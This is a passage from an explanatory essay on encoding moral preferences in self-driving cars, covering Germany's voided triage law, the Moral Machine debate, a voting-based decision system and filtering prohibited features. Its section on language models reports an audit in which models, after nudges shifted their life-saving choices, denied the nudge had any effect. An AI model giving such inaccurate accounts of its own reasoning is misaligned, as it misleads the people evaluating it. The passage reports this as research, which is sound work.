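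Public support for counting age is also less uniform than the global average suggests. Awad and colleagues found a weaker preference for the young in collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. In a survey that Paulo and colleagues describe, 61% of respondents preferred treating young and old equally when given that option. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about age because the life-years and fair innings arguments are both serious. Rule 9 prohibits German cars from counting age, but it doesn't refute either argument.

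### Germany's triage law and the 2025 ruling

German lawmakers faced the same question about hospital patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might pass them over if intensive care ran short. In 2021 the court held that the legislature had to protect them. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which regulated triage, the allocation of scarce treatment among patients who need it.

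According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival. It expressly excluded disability, age and frailty. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Once a patient had a ventilator, doctors could not take it away to give it to a new patient with better chances. These rules applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

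The words "current" and "short-term" excluded life-years altogether, so a patient likely to survive the illness and live two more years ranked equally with one likely to survive it and live forty. Age still mattered in practice, because older patients often have a lower chance of surviving a severe infection. The ban on withdrawing treatment also made order of arrival decisive. That order doesn't reflect a person's worth, but it can depend on how close someone lives to a hospital or how quickly relatives call an ambulance.

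Section 5c is no longer law. Doctors challenged it, and the court ruled in their favour on 23 September 2025. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, declares the section void because it conflicts with the constitutional freedom of occupation. According to the Library of Congress, the judges ruled this way because the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which is a matter for Germany's states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The ruling treats the section as never having been in force. The court did not examine whether the criteria themselves were constitutional.

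The Deutscher Behindertenrat, the national council of disability organisations, stresses that the court did not reject the substance of the rules. A paper from the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's state parliament, describes a considerable gap in protection that leaves disabled and older people uncertain. The Berlin Senate (2025), the state government, said on 24 November 2025 that it would work with the other states towards a nationally coordinated rule.

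The 2021 duty still binds legislators, but it concerns disability. The constitutional article behind it lists disability and sex, among other grounds, but not age. A new state law must therefore protect disabled patients, though it is less clear that it must exclude age as strictly as section 5c did.

### Species

In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about humans and pets, every character the car hits dies. Rule 7 goes further by giving priority to preventing any personal injury, so a car should kill a dog rather than break someone's wrist. The Ethics Commission describes animals as sentient and says that a car should protect highly developed animals rather than property if no person is at risk. But it states, without explaining why, that animals cannot have the same status as humans.

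In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that species membership as such is morally irrelevant, like race or sex, and calls a preference for one's own species "speciesism". He holds that the capacity to suffer gives a being interests, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. On this view, "human" is a useful feature only so far as it stands for other facts, such as sentience or the ability to make plans.

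Singer's argument would change fewer driving decisions than one might expect from its reputation. He accepts that killing a being with plans and a sense of its own future is usually worse than killing one without them, so he too would have reason to spare an ordinary adult over a cat. His view differs most from Rule 7 when an animal has more at stake than a person. A dog's interest in avoiding an agonising death is plausibly greater than a person's interest in avoiding a bruise, and Rule 7 does not take that difference into account.

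Some defenders of human priority reply that every human has a dignity that does not depend on abilities. Others think people may show special loyalty to fellow humans, as they do to their families. Singer would answer that racists also appeal to loyalty, so defenders have to explain why this loyalty is different.

A practical reply to Singer may be stronger when choosing features. If designers replaced "human" with mental capacities, the model would also rank humans against each other, placing newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities below other people. That would be a distinction by "mental constitution", which Rule 9 prohibits. Someone who agrees with Singer in theory could therefore still prefer to give a car the blunt feature "human", which treats all people alike.

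A standard preference model cannot easily express the priority in Rule 7, because it sums the weights of those spared. Suppose sparing a person has a weight of 3 and sparing a dog a weight of 0.5. One person scores 3 and seven dogs score 3.5, so the model favours the dogs. Designers can prevent this by giving each person a weight larger than the total for any possible group of animals, or by applying Rule 7 before the model computes any scores.

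Visitors to the Moral Machine did not always put humans first either. In Awad and colleagues' ranking of single characters, visitors spared a criminal more readily than a cat but slightly less readily than a dog. The average preference for humans agrees with Rule 7, but the preference for a dog over a criminal conflicts with it.

### Lawfulness

An illegal crossing may matter because it shows that someone took a risk voluntarily. A pedestrian who steps out on red relies on drivers to stop, while one who crosses on green follows the rules and trusts others to do the same. If one of them must be harmed, it seems fairer that it be the person who helped create the danger. This argument compares their claims and does not imply that the jaywalker has done anything terrible. A harsher argument appeals to desert, the idea that wrongdoing weakens a person's claim to protection.

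The obvious objection to the argument from desert is that death is disproportionate, since crossing on red is a minor offence and no court would impose death for it. The argument from voluntary risk avoids this objection but holds only if the person chose the risk. A child may not understand the signal, someone with dementia may not notice it, and a slow walker may start on green and still be on the road when the light changes. Jaques observes that in a place as busy as Manhattan, pedestrians who never jaywalk might never get across. Crossing on red is therefore a poor sign of voluntary risk, although it is easy to detect.

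Differences between countries fit this worry. Awad and colleagues found that visitors from poorer countries, and from countries with a weaker rule of law, were more tolerant of illegal crossing. The correlations were modest, at 0.34 with national income per head and 0.30 with the rule of law. The researchers suggest that people in these countries see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. Visitors may infer less about a pedestrian's character from crossing on red if they live in a city where everyone does it.

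The last sentence of Rule 9 states that parties involved in creating "mobility risks" must not sacrifice parties who are not involved. Awad and colleagues connect this sentence with the preference for lawful pedestrians. The Ethics Commission, however, explains it in terms of drivers and other car users, who need not give up their own lives but may not sacrifice bystanders to save themselves. The rule does not specify whether a pedestrian who crosses on red counts as involved.

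A European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, offers a further reason for caution. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) hold that traffic rules are a means to road safety, so even a car may sometimes have to break one, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through. It would be odd to accept this for cars but treat a pedestrian's breach as decisive whatever the reason for it.

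### What if every car followed the rule?

The arguments so far compare the people in a single accident. Jaques thinks this is a mistake, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A manufacturer that programs a preference makes the same decision for every car, whereas a human driver who swerves makes it once, and people then have to live with the consequences of the manufacturer's choice. She therefore proposes asking what kind of world a rule would create and who would be better or worse off in it.

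Her first case is a rule that cars should spare the young over the old. She imagines a supermarket car park where children run about safely because they know the cars will avoid them. The cars veer around the children and hit older people, so a preference that may have seemed kind in one dilemma soon stops older people from going shopping and drives them out of public space.

Jaques makes a similar case against counting lawfulness. If cars try to avoid only the pedestrians who cross legally, the rule amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. She writes that people do small wrong things and do not deserve to die for them.

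This objection is decisive against the rule as she describes it, under which a car need not avoid a jaywalker at all. It has less force against a narrower rule, under which cars must avoid everyone if they can, and lawfulness counts only when they must hit one of two people. Nobody then targets jaywalkers, and supporters can say they are distributing an unavoidable harm, not punishing an offence. They would still have to explain why lawfulness should count when crossing on red is weak evidence of a free choice.

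In the car park example, the effect of always sparing the child depends on how often cars must choose between a child and an older person. Suppose that an older pedestrian's life is at stake in each of 100 crashes. In 99 of them, the car cannot avoid killing the pedestrian. In the other, it must hit either the pedestrian or a child. Cars that always spared the child would kill 100 older pedestrians, compared with an average of 99.5 if they chose at random. That increase of about half a percent would hardly keep older people away from the shops. Such choices could become more common, as Jaques's example suggests, because children who expect cars to spare them may take more risks. A thought experiment cannot settle whether they would do so often enough to keep older people away.

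Jaques can still object that older people have the same right as anyone else to go to the shops, and that a public rule should not rank them lower even if few people die because of it. This is a good objection, but it comes from moral equality, which she defends separately, and it would apply even to a rule that no car ever needed to use.

### Do innocent-looking features pass?

The test also excludes some rules that mention no personal features. Jaques considers a rule that cars must avoid pedestrians in the street even if they have to swerve onto a sidewalk. The rule fails because, if every car followed it, people would lose the protection they get from staying out of traffic and would be safer walking in the road than on the sidewalk.

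Counting the number of people at risk raises a similar problem, which Jaques does not discuss. If every car spares the larger group, people who walk alone carry more of the risk, and some people, such as widowed pensioners, are alone much more often. The disadvantage resembles the one in the car park, though it is probably weaker. If the test excludes every rule that shifts risk towards an identifiable group, it excludes number as well as age. The test could allow small shifts, but then it cannot by itself exclude age when the effect of age is equally small.

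Anyone who thinks the number of lives should count needs an additional reason, and the German commission's argument about risk before an accident provides part of one. Most people are sometimes alone and sometimes in a group, so a rule that saves more lives could lower the risk for almost everyone. But the commission's condition was that the rule lower everyone's risk equally, which it does not do.

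A rule that cars should always brake and stay in their lane is predictable and favours no type of person, but a car following it would kill five people in its path even when it could have swerved and killed one. Jaques accepts that her test will leave hard choices. She suggests that a random rule may be the fair one for some of them, once engineers and planners have done what they can to prevent them. Guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines would make such choices arise less often.

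Features of people can also pass the test if cars use them before an accident becomes unavoidable. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend comparing each group's share of road harm with its share of time on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of road use but 12% of deaths. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists and leave them more space. The experts suggest that similar caution may be right around young children, whose movements are hard to predict, and around wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. They insist that the extra caution around cyclists corrects an existing inequality in risk, so it does not mean valuing a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's.

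They allow extra protection for a group only if a car can recognise the group reliably, evidence shows that its members suffer disproportionate harm, and the protection does not raise the total harm to other road users above its present level. Older people can also accept a world in which every car slows down near children. The feature "child" can thus be legitimate in a rule about speed and distance even if it is prohibited in a rule about whom to hit.

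The line between these two uses is not always clear. A car that gives children more room may be closer to an adult when something goes wrong, and so may hit the adult. Bonnefon and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable by default if the car distributed risk properly throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features only once an accident is unavoidable, and the European experts doubt that anyone can pinpoint that moment.

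## Do studies that include such features expose prejudice or lend it authority?

"The Moral Machine experiment", published in *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, asked millions of people to choose between men and women and between executives and homeless people. It did not propose that cars should favour women or executives. Defenders of such studies think researchers have to measure a prejudice before anyone can guard against it. Critics think the questions draw out prejudices people would not want a car to act on, and that the published figures make those prejudices look like a respectable opinion about how cars should behave.

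### How a question can suggest its own answer

Jaques notes that visitors to the site must decide which of two small groups the car will kill, knowing only what the pictures show about them. She argues that people in that position will "latch onto whatever features are presented" to find a difference between the two sides. If the dilemma sets a large woman against a fit man, visitors will use size and gender because the site has given them little else.

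Jaques concludes that the answers will be arbitrary at best and will more often follow people's biases. She also thinks that by displaying fitness and occupation and leaving out almost everything else, the site "suggests and even advocates for" the view that these features matter morally. She accepts that visitors had their biases before they arrived, but she denies that the site therefore records them neutrally.

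She somewhat exaggerates how few grounds visitors have for choosing. The two outcomes in every dilemma also differ in at least one other respect, such as whether the car has to swerve. Awad and colleagues point out that visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen on some other ground. If millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero. That is correct, but nothing on the site invited visitors to answer this way. They would have had to think of a rule such as "always let the car stay on course" and stick to it while looking at pictures of babies and pensioners.

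Her claim about the site's message is harder to assess because it concerns what visitors believe afterwards. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues report that exposure to such dilemmas had no detectable bad effect on people's trust in self-driving cars or their excitement about them. But someone could trust the cars as much as before and still leave the site believing that an executive's life counts for more. A better test would show dilemmas about status to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone whether status should matter.

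The philosopher John Harris objects to how researchers use the answers. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he reconstructs the project as a four-step argument. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they present those preferences as accepted solutions that manufacturers and buyers can rely on. Third, they treat the public's agreement as a moral licence. Fourth, they use that licence to justify programming cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris rejects all four steps. The third is the weakest, because a majority can agree on an injustice.

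Harris's criticism is unfair to the *Nature* article, in which Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow the public. It applies much better to a voting system that used the same data and that some members of the team helped to build.

### What people choose when they can choose equality

Bigman and Gray tested whether the forced choice caused the unequal answers. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations in age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. They compared two randomly assigned groups, one of 1,129 people who had to choose a side, as on the Moral Machine, and one of 1,223 who could also answer that cars should treat both sides equally.

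The eight questions were simpler than the Moral Machine's. There was one for each of its attributes except species, and each asked about a general policy. For example, participants in the forced group had to decide whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people.

In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while in the group with the extra option, 97.9% chose equal treatment. These were different people, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. If it did, at least 85.6% of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would save women if forced to choose but would choose equal treatment if they could. These choices are consistent, because a person can think one of two unequal policies is less bad and still think both are wrong.

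The 87.7% figure is also much higher than the Moral Machine's figure of about 56%. Bigman and Gray stress that their forced group reproduced the pattern of the Moral Machine's results, and it did favour the same sides. But their participants had only gender to consider, while the Moral Machine's visitors could also respond to traffic lights and swerving. A slight preference for women can decide nearly every answer when there is nothing else to consider. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the higher figure is what one would expect if Jaques is right about how people use the features in front of them.

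Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to test whether participants had liked the equality option only because it did not mention killing. This time the option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

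In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One made its decisions using only structural features, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also used personal features. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. However, they could only accept or reject the personal features as a set. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives had no car that matched their view, and might have rejected the second one because of status alone. The study therefore shows that people dislike the whole set of personal features, but not that nine in ten object to each of them.

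Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars with that bias on the road. They argue that the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status, which the site did include.

The analogy with race works well for gender and status. It is weaker for age, because there are serious arguments for giving priority to the young and none for giving priority to a race. But it raises a problem for anyone who defends the Moral Machine's list of features, which left out race. Race would have been one of the most useful features to include if asking about a feature is harmless and helps to uncover bias. If asking about race would have been offensive, a defender has to explain why asking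 people to rank the homeless was not offensive.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad and colleagues replied in the same journal. They accept that visitors had no way to state a preference for equality, but they doubt that Bigman and Gray measured that preference fairly. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one, which made the equal option attractive whatever people thought of equality. Fewer participants would probably have chosen it if it had been described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

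They find support for this in Bigman and Gray's own results. When the second study put killing back into the wording of the equality option, the share of people choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, since the first study used British and American samples matched to the population and the second used an online panel of Americans. The drop for gender was only about five points. So the wording seems to matter a good deal for some attributes, but it cannot account for majorities of 85% to 93% in favor of ignoring gender, fitness and status.

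The team also had unpublished data from the sliders in the site's optional survey. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could favour treating both equally by putting it in the middle. The midpoint had no label, so loaded wording could not affect it. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 585,531 visitors who had moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the sliders.

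For eight of the nine attributes, the sliders roughly matched the choices. Visitors who had strongly favoured humans, larger groups, young people and lawful pedestrians in the dilemmas also favoured them on the sliders. The dilemmas had shown only weak effects for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, and the most common slider position for these was equality. Only social status differed clearly, as visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but wanted to treat them equally on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reveal an implicit bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

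The sliders had a flaw too. Each one started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference rather than in the middle. The site calculated this estimate from the visitor's answers to the dilemmas, so somebody who had saved the young each time would find the age slider already pushed towards the baby. People who adjust a number from a given starting point tend to stop too soon, which psychologists call anchoring. A visitor who believed in equal treatment might therefore drag the slider only part of the way back to the middle.

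To deal with this, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider using only the visitors who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This excludes people who ignored a slider. They were a real problem, because only 190,862 visitors, about a third of the total, moved the least-used slider. But the repeated analysis does not remove anchoring, which affects people who do move the slider. Starting half of the sliders at the midpoint, or at random positions, would have shown how large the effect was.

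Anchoring would pull the sliders towards the choices, so the match on age is weak evidence that visitors wanted cars to favour the young. The gap on status is strong evidence that what visitors wanted differed from what they chose, because they had to move the sliders away from their starting position to create it.

| Attribute | Side favoured in the dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed | Most common view on the sliders |
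|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women (56%) | 97.9% for equality, or 92.6% after rewording | Equality |
| Fitness | Fit (58%) | 88.8% for equality after rewording | Equality |
| Social status | Higher (68%) | 84.7% for equality after rewording | Equality |
| Age | Young (75%) | About 80% for equality before rewording | Save the young |
| Lawfulness | Legal crossing (68%) | 53.1% for sparing the lawful after rewording | Save the lawful |

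The two teams agree more about gender, fitness and status than the tone of their exchange suggests. Using different methods, both found that equal treatment was the most common view when people could express it. The Moral Machine's effects for these attributes are therefore poor evidence of what people want a self-driving car to do. Both methods found substantial support for considering lawfulness, although in Bigman and Gray's first study more people chose equality than either of the other answers.

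Whether people want young and old treated equally remains unsettled. Bigman and Gray's favourable wording probably raised the figure for equality, and the starting position of the sliders probably lowered it. The survey described by Paulo and colleagues, in which 61% chose to treat young and old equally, falls between the two. Many people may also have no settled view, and may think of fairness when asked about a general policy but of the baby when shown a picture of one, a possibility that Awad and colleagues raise themselves.

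### Hidden bias in language models

The dispute has since recurred over studies of chatbots rather than people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives differently depending on nationality. The original study had made the model choose, for example, between saving some number of people in one country and some number in another. Khan and colleagues paired each of 11 countries with every other and asked the model to rate its preference on two scales. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but answered "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

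A neutral answer does not show that the bias was never there. Khan and colleagues warn against treating such rankings as deep facts about a model when they may be products of the question, but a neutral answer is also a product of the question. A model might have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable thing to write about human lives and still favour one nationality in a task that never mentions preferences. Researchers can find out only by testing its behaviour under other conditions.

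Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this kind in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models from five families to choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. They repeated each question with a nudge towards one group, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save it, and again with the same nudge towards the other group. An impartial model should respond about equally to both nudges.

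In 44% of the cases where a model had at first shown no detectable preference, one nudge moved it significantly further than the other. Sometimes a nudge had the opposite effect. DeepSeek normally saved six old people over five young people, but after a nudge towards the old, it saved the young in six trials out of eight.

The models' own explanations were little help. Blandfort and colleagues asked them afterwards whether anything in the question was meant to influence them. In 78% of the trials where a nudge had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the nudge but denied that it had made any difference. Uneven reactions to nudges are not the same as valuing one group's lives more, and some may reflect how a model responds to pressure in general. But an evaluator who checked only the first, neutral answers would have missed them.

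This is a strong argument for including features such as wealth and nationality in a test. It also shows that a test can include a feature without suggesting that the feature matters. Nobody who reads the study will think that left-handed people might deserve to die first. An audit tests whether a system uses a feature it should ignore, and readers understand a positive result as a fault. The Moral Machine, by contrast, asked visitors what a self-driving car should do, so readers could take a positive result as a recommendation.

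### Why officials might need to know

Awad and colleagues defend the Moral Machine study mainly by arguing that officials who reject a popular preference will have to explain themselves, and can prepare to do so only if they know that the preference exists. Their example is a rule that puts jaywalkers at a disadvantage. Among the five countries ranked best prepared for self-driving cars in 2018, the preference for lawful pedestrians was above the world average in some and below it in others. The researchers expect such a rule to be widely accepted in the Netherlands and Singapore but think it might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain.

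Researchers outside the team have reached a similar conclusion. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares dilemmas presented in virtual reality and as text. It reports that the number of victims influenced people's decisions most, followed by age and then gender. Deciding by age or gender conflicts with the German prohibition on personal features, and the paper warns manufacturers and legislators that this conflict could affect public acceptance of automated driving.

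But an accurate forecast of public anger depends on how opinion is measured. About two thirds of the Moral Machine's choices favoured the person of higher status, so a minister who saw only those choices might expect resistance to a car that treats executives and homeless people alike. The slider responses suggest that people would instead object to a car that favoured executives. To anticipate protests, an official needs to ask people what they think of a rule and include equal treatment among the possible answers. Forced choices can still help show how people might decide under pressure when they have no rule to follow.

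That second kind of knowledge matters in hospitals. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* mentions earlier research in which people deciding whom to save in an emergency always put non-disabled people first. Most of those people would presumably say that disabled patients have equal worth. A health ministry that relied on such statements would see no need to protect disabled patients from being passed over, the danger that led disabled Germans to go to the Constitutional Court.

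The same paper proposes a way to use public preferences without simply adopting them. Researchers collect people's attitudes and pass them to a deliberative process, which screens them for bias and compares them with the leading ethical theories. An attitude may shape policy only if it is widely held, survives the screening and has strong support from several theories that otherwise disagree. A preference for saving more lives is likely to meet these conditions, unlike a preference for saving women over men.

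This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives the survey a smaller role than it may appear to have. Whoever screens the preferences must already know which ones are biases, because the survey cannot show this. Public agreement adds some reassurance when the theories converge, but when they conflict, as they do about age, no public preference, however strong, can satisfy the conditions.

The Moral Machine team would give the public a larger role in such cases. In their Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team write that nobody should translate the site's data directly into policy or hand them to engineers to code into cars. They acknowledge that racist or sexist attitudes would be an unacceptable basis for a machine's decisions. But they also suggest that experts who cannot agree might use citizens' preferences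 as a tiebreaker. A tiebreaker decides the outcome, so an expert panel split evenly over age would end up with cars that favour the young, based on a survey that gave respondents no way to choose equal treatment.

### From a survey to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues had already gone much further in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using the Moral Machine's data to build a system that chooses whom a car should hit. They explain that the website's original purpose was to understand how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised the data could also "automate decisions". Three of them, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, also co-wrote the *Nature* article published a year later.

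They argue that society cannot wait for philosophers to agree on the correct principles, so machines should use the combined opinions of the public. Their system does this in four steps:

1. Collect choices. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters.
2. Estimate a set of weights for each voter. The method is close to the one behind other moral preference models, with a slightly different S-shaped curve. There are 23 features, made up of a count for each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
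3. Average the weights of all the voters to produce a single set. A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million separate models.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fourth step gives the same result as many kinds of election. If the voters' preferences follow the average model, the option with the highest score will always win or tie for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The designers therefore do not have to choose between the common voting rules, and the outcome depends only on the features, the weights and the selection of voters.

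The researchers also checked whether averaging loses much information. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the system's choice with the result of an election among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. The average is therefore a faithful summary of the individual models, but the test doesn't establish that each model describes its voter well, let alone that the choices are morally right.

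The individual models may be inaccurate, because each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only 10 features, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to identify the right winner 84% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error from careless or confused answers to cancel out in the average. Averaging does cancel random errors, because some voters err in one direction and some in the other, but it does not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

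### How a slight preference becomes a fixed rule

The last step also makes preferences more extreme than they were in the survey. Suppose 100 voters judge a choice between saving a homeless man and saving another man, with everything else equal. Ninety-eight of them give both lives a weight of 1, while two give the homeless man's life a weight of 0 and the other man's a weight of 1. The average weights are 0.98 for the homeless man and 1 for the other man. Because the system always picks the higher score, however small the difference, it spares the other man every time.

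In this example, 98% of the voters believe in equality, but their belief doesn't affect the outcome. A weight of zero for social status counts as an abstention, but these voters wanted to forbid the car from considering status at all. The same mechanism would make a car save the woman in every otherwise equal case, even though the Moral Machine's respondents preferred women only mildly, in about 56% of choices. Bigman and Gray's finding is therefore more damaging to the voting system than to the survey. A survey that leaves out the equality option gives a misleading description, which later research can correct, but a system built on the survey would apply the error to every accident.

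A reporter asked Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who worked on the system, whom it would choose to kill in various situations. According to The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, it would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who is not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone who is not homeless. Yet when visitors to the Moral Machine, on whose behalf the system would choose, could state their views on sliders, the most common view was that status should not count.

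Procaccia told The Outline that the system was a "proof of concept" and not ready for use, and that its appeal depends on whether one thinks democracy is the right approach. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, replied that a machine that learns from a crowd is only as ethical as the crowd. Another problem with the appeal to democracy is that democratic countries protect some rights from majority decisions and usually let people debate a proposal before they vote on it. The Moral Machine's visitors did not know that their clicks would count as votes.

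Noothigattu and colleagues saw part of the problem. They ask whether gender and profession should help determine "who lives and who dies", and say the choice of features may be contentious. They also intended the system only for cases that technical solutions and legal rules had failed to settle, so a car in Germany would first have to obey the ban on personal features. They attribute at least some of the system's limitations to its being a first version, but they expect the choice of features to be a major issue for any ethical system based on machine learning. Engineers could delete the weights for gender and status afterwards, although that raises other difficulties.

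*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues more generally that the voting system moved a descriptive project into normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do. If researchers judge an algorithm by how closely its decisions match a survey, they are using the survey as a substitute for moral facts. Harris also objects to treating agreement as permission in this way.

Researchers can take that step without building anything that makes decisions. Takemoto measured the distance between language models and humans on nine effects. He stresses that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answers, but he describes a smaller distance as better "alignment" and suggests that developers could use the results to weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability".

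On that measure, a model scores worse for treating people equally. A model that matched the visitors perfectly on five attributes and gave no weight to age, gender, fitness or social status, as the German rules require, would have a distance from the human result of the square root of 0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35², or about 0.63, where a perfect score is zero. To improve its score, its developers would have to make it favour the young, the fit, women and executives.

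## How can a prohibited feature be kept from influencing the model?

A model that treats people equally has to ignore part of what respondents chose, and its makers need a reason to do so. The economist John Harsanyi defended a similar exclusion in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977). He was a preference utilitarian, so he judged a society by how far its members get what they want, but he refused to count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that people's duties to one another rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

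Harsanyi's exclusion covers few of the preferences that the Moral Machine recorded. A visitor who spares a woman rather than a man probably bears men no malice. Harsanyi also wanted to replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. People might then no longer prefer to spare executives, but nobody can directly observe whether they would.

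In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin compared two kinds of filter. An output filter counts every preference and then blocks certain results, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. Goodin argued for input filters because a state that adds up its citizens' contempt for a minority has already shown the minority disrespect, even if a court later blocks the policy. In a self-driving car, the model could use gender under an output filter, which would then overrule any decision that depended on it, while an input filter would remove gender before the model scored the options.

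One objection to filtering is that whoever builds the filter imposes their own morality. A developer who deletes age, for example, overrules people who have thought carefully about the fair innings argument and accept it. Goodin's main reply is that many grounds for filtering come from people's own preferences. Someone may react to a stranger's race and wish that they didn't, so ignoring the reaction respects what they want on reflection. People may also agree to give up their wishes about how others should live if everyone else does the same.

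This reply works for people who regret their prejudices, but not for those who endorse them. Goodin accepted that some people hold malevolent preferences on principle and would keep them on reflection, so a thorough filter might need a moral standard from outside people's own views. Such a filter would impose a morality. Laws against discrimination rightly do the same, but a legislature has to defend them in public, whereas an engineer can delete a column of data without telling anyone.

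### Four methods and one example

Researchers who have decided to exclude a feature can go about it in four ways:

1. Hide it, so that respondents never learn, for example, whether a patient is a man or a woman.
2. Omit it, which means showing it to respondents but fitting the model without it.
3. Zero it, by fitting the model with the feature included and then setting its weight to zero.
4. Correct for it, by asking respondents which features they reject on reflection and working out what they would have chosen without them.

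An invented example shows how the results differ. Suppose that people rate the strength of each patient's claim to a kidney, and that their ratings follow this formula:

rating = 0.4 × dependents + 0.6 × gender

"Dependents" is 1 for a patient who supports someone and 0 for anyone else, and "gender" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The rules allow dependents and prohibit gender, so the researchers want to keep the 0.4 for dependents and remove the 0.6 for gender.

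### Omitting gender

Imagine that 75% of the patients with dependents are women, compared with 25% of those without. The difference between these shares, 0.5, is the slope of gender on dependents, written d. It lets an analyst split gender into a part that dependents predict and a remainder that has no correlation with dependents:

gender = 0.25 + d × dependents + remainder

Putting this into the rating formula gives:

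rating = 0.15 + (0.4 + 0.6d) × dependents + 0.6 × remainder

If an analyst omits gender, dependents is the only feature left, and linear regression gives it a weight of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This weight equals the difference between the average rating of patients with dependents, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, and that of patients without, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

The extra 0.3 is the respondents' preference for women, which is now part of the weight on having dependents, a permitted feature. If each year on the waiting list has a weight of 0.1, having dependents counts as much as seven years of waiting instead of four. Three quarters of the patients who gain are women, but nobody reading the list of weights would notice, because men with dependents gain as well.

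A survey can prevent this by assigning gender and dependents to imaginary patients with separate coin tosses, so that women make up half of the patients with dependents and half of those without. Then d is zero, and omitting gender leaves the correct weight of 0.4. The problem returns when a model learns from records of real decisions, or when the survey's design makes two features correlated. Every pregnant character in the Moral Machine is a woman, so if a model omits the feature "female", its weight on "pregnant" can include some of the preference for women.

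Even the correct weight does not give women and men equal average scores in a population where more women have dependents. Suppose half of the patients on a waiting list are women and half have dependents, with the same correlation as before. Three quarters of the women then have dependents, compared with a quarter of the men. With the correct weight of 0.4 on dependents, women score 0.3 on average and men 0.1, a gap of 0.2. With the inflated weight of 0.7, the gap is 0.35.

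*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) explains that American anti-discrimination law distinguishes these two problems. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a proxy for it, to make a decision. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule has unequal results for different groups. The extra 0.15 in the gap is disparate treatment because it comes from a preference about gender. The remaining 0.2 comes from a real difference in family circumstances, and whether it is unfair depends on whether dependents should count at all.

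### A complication with forced choices

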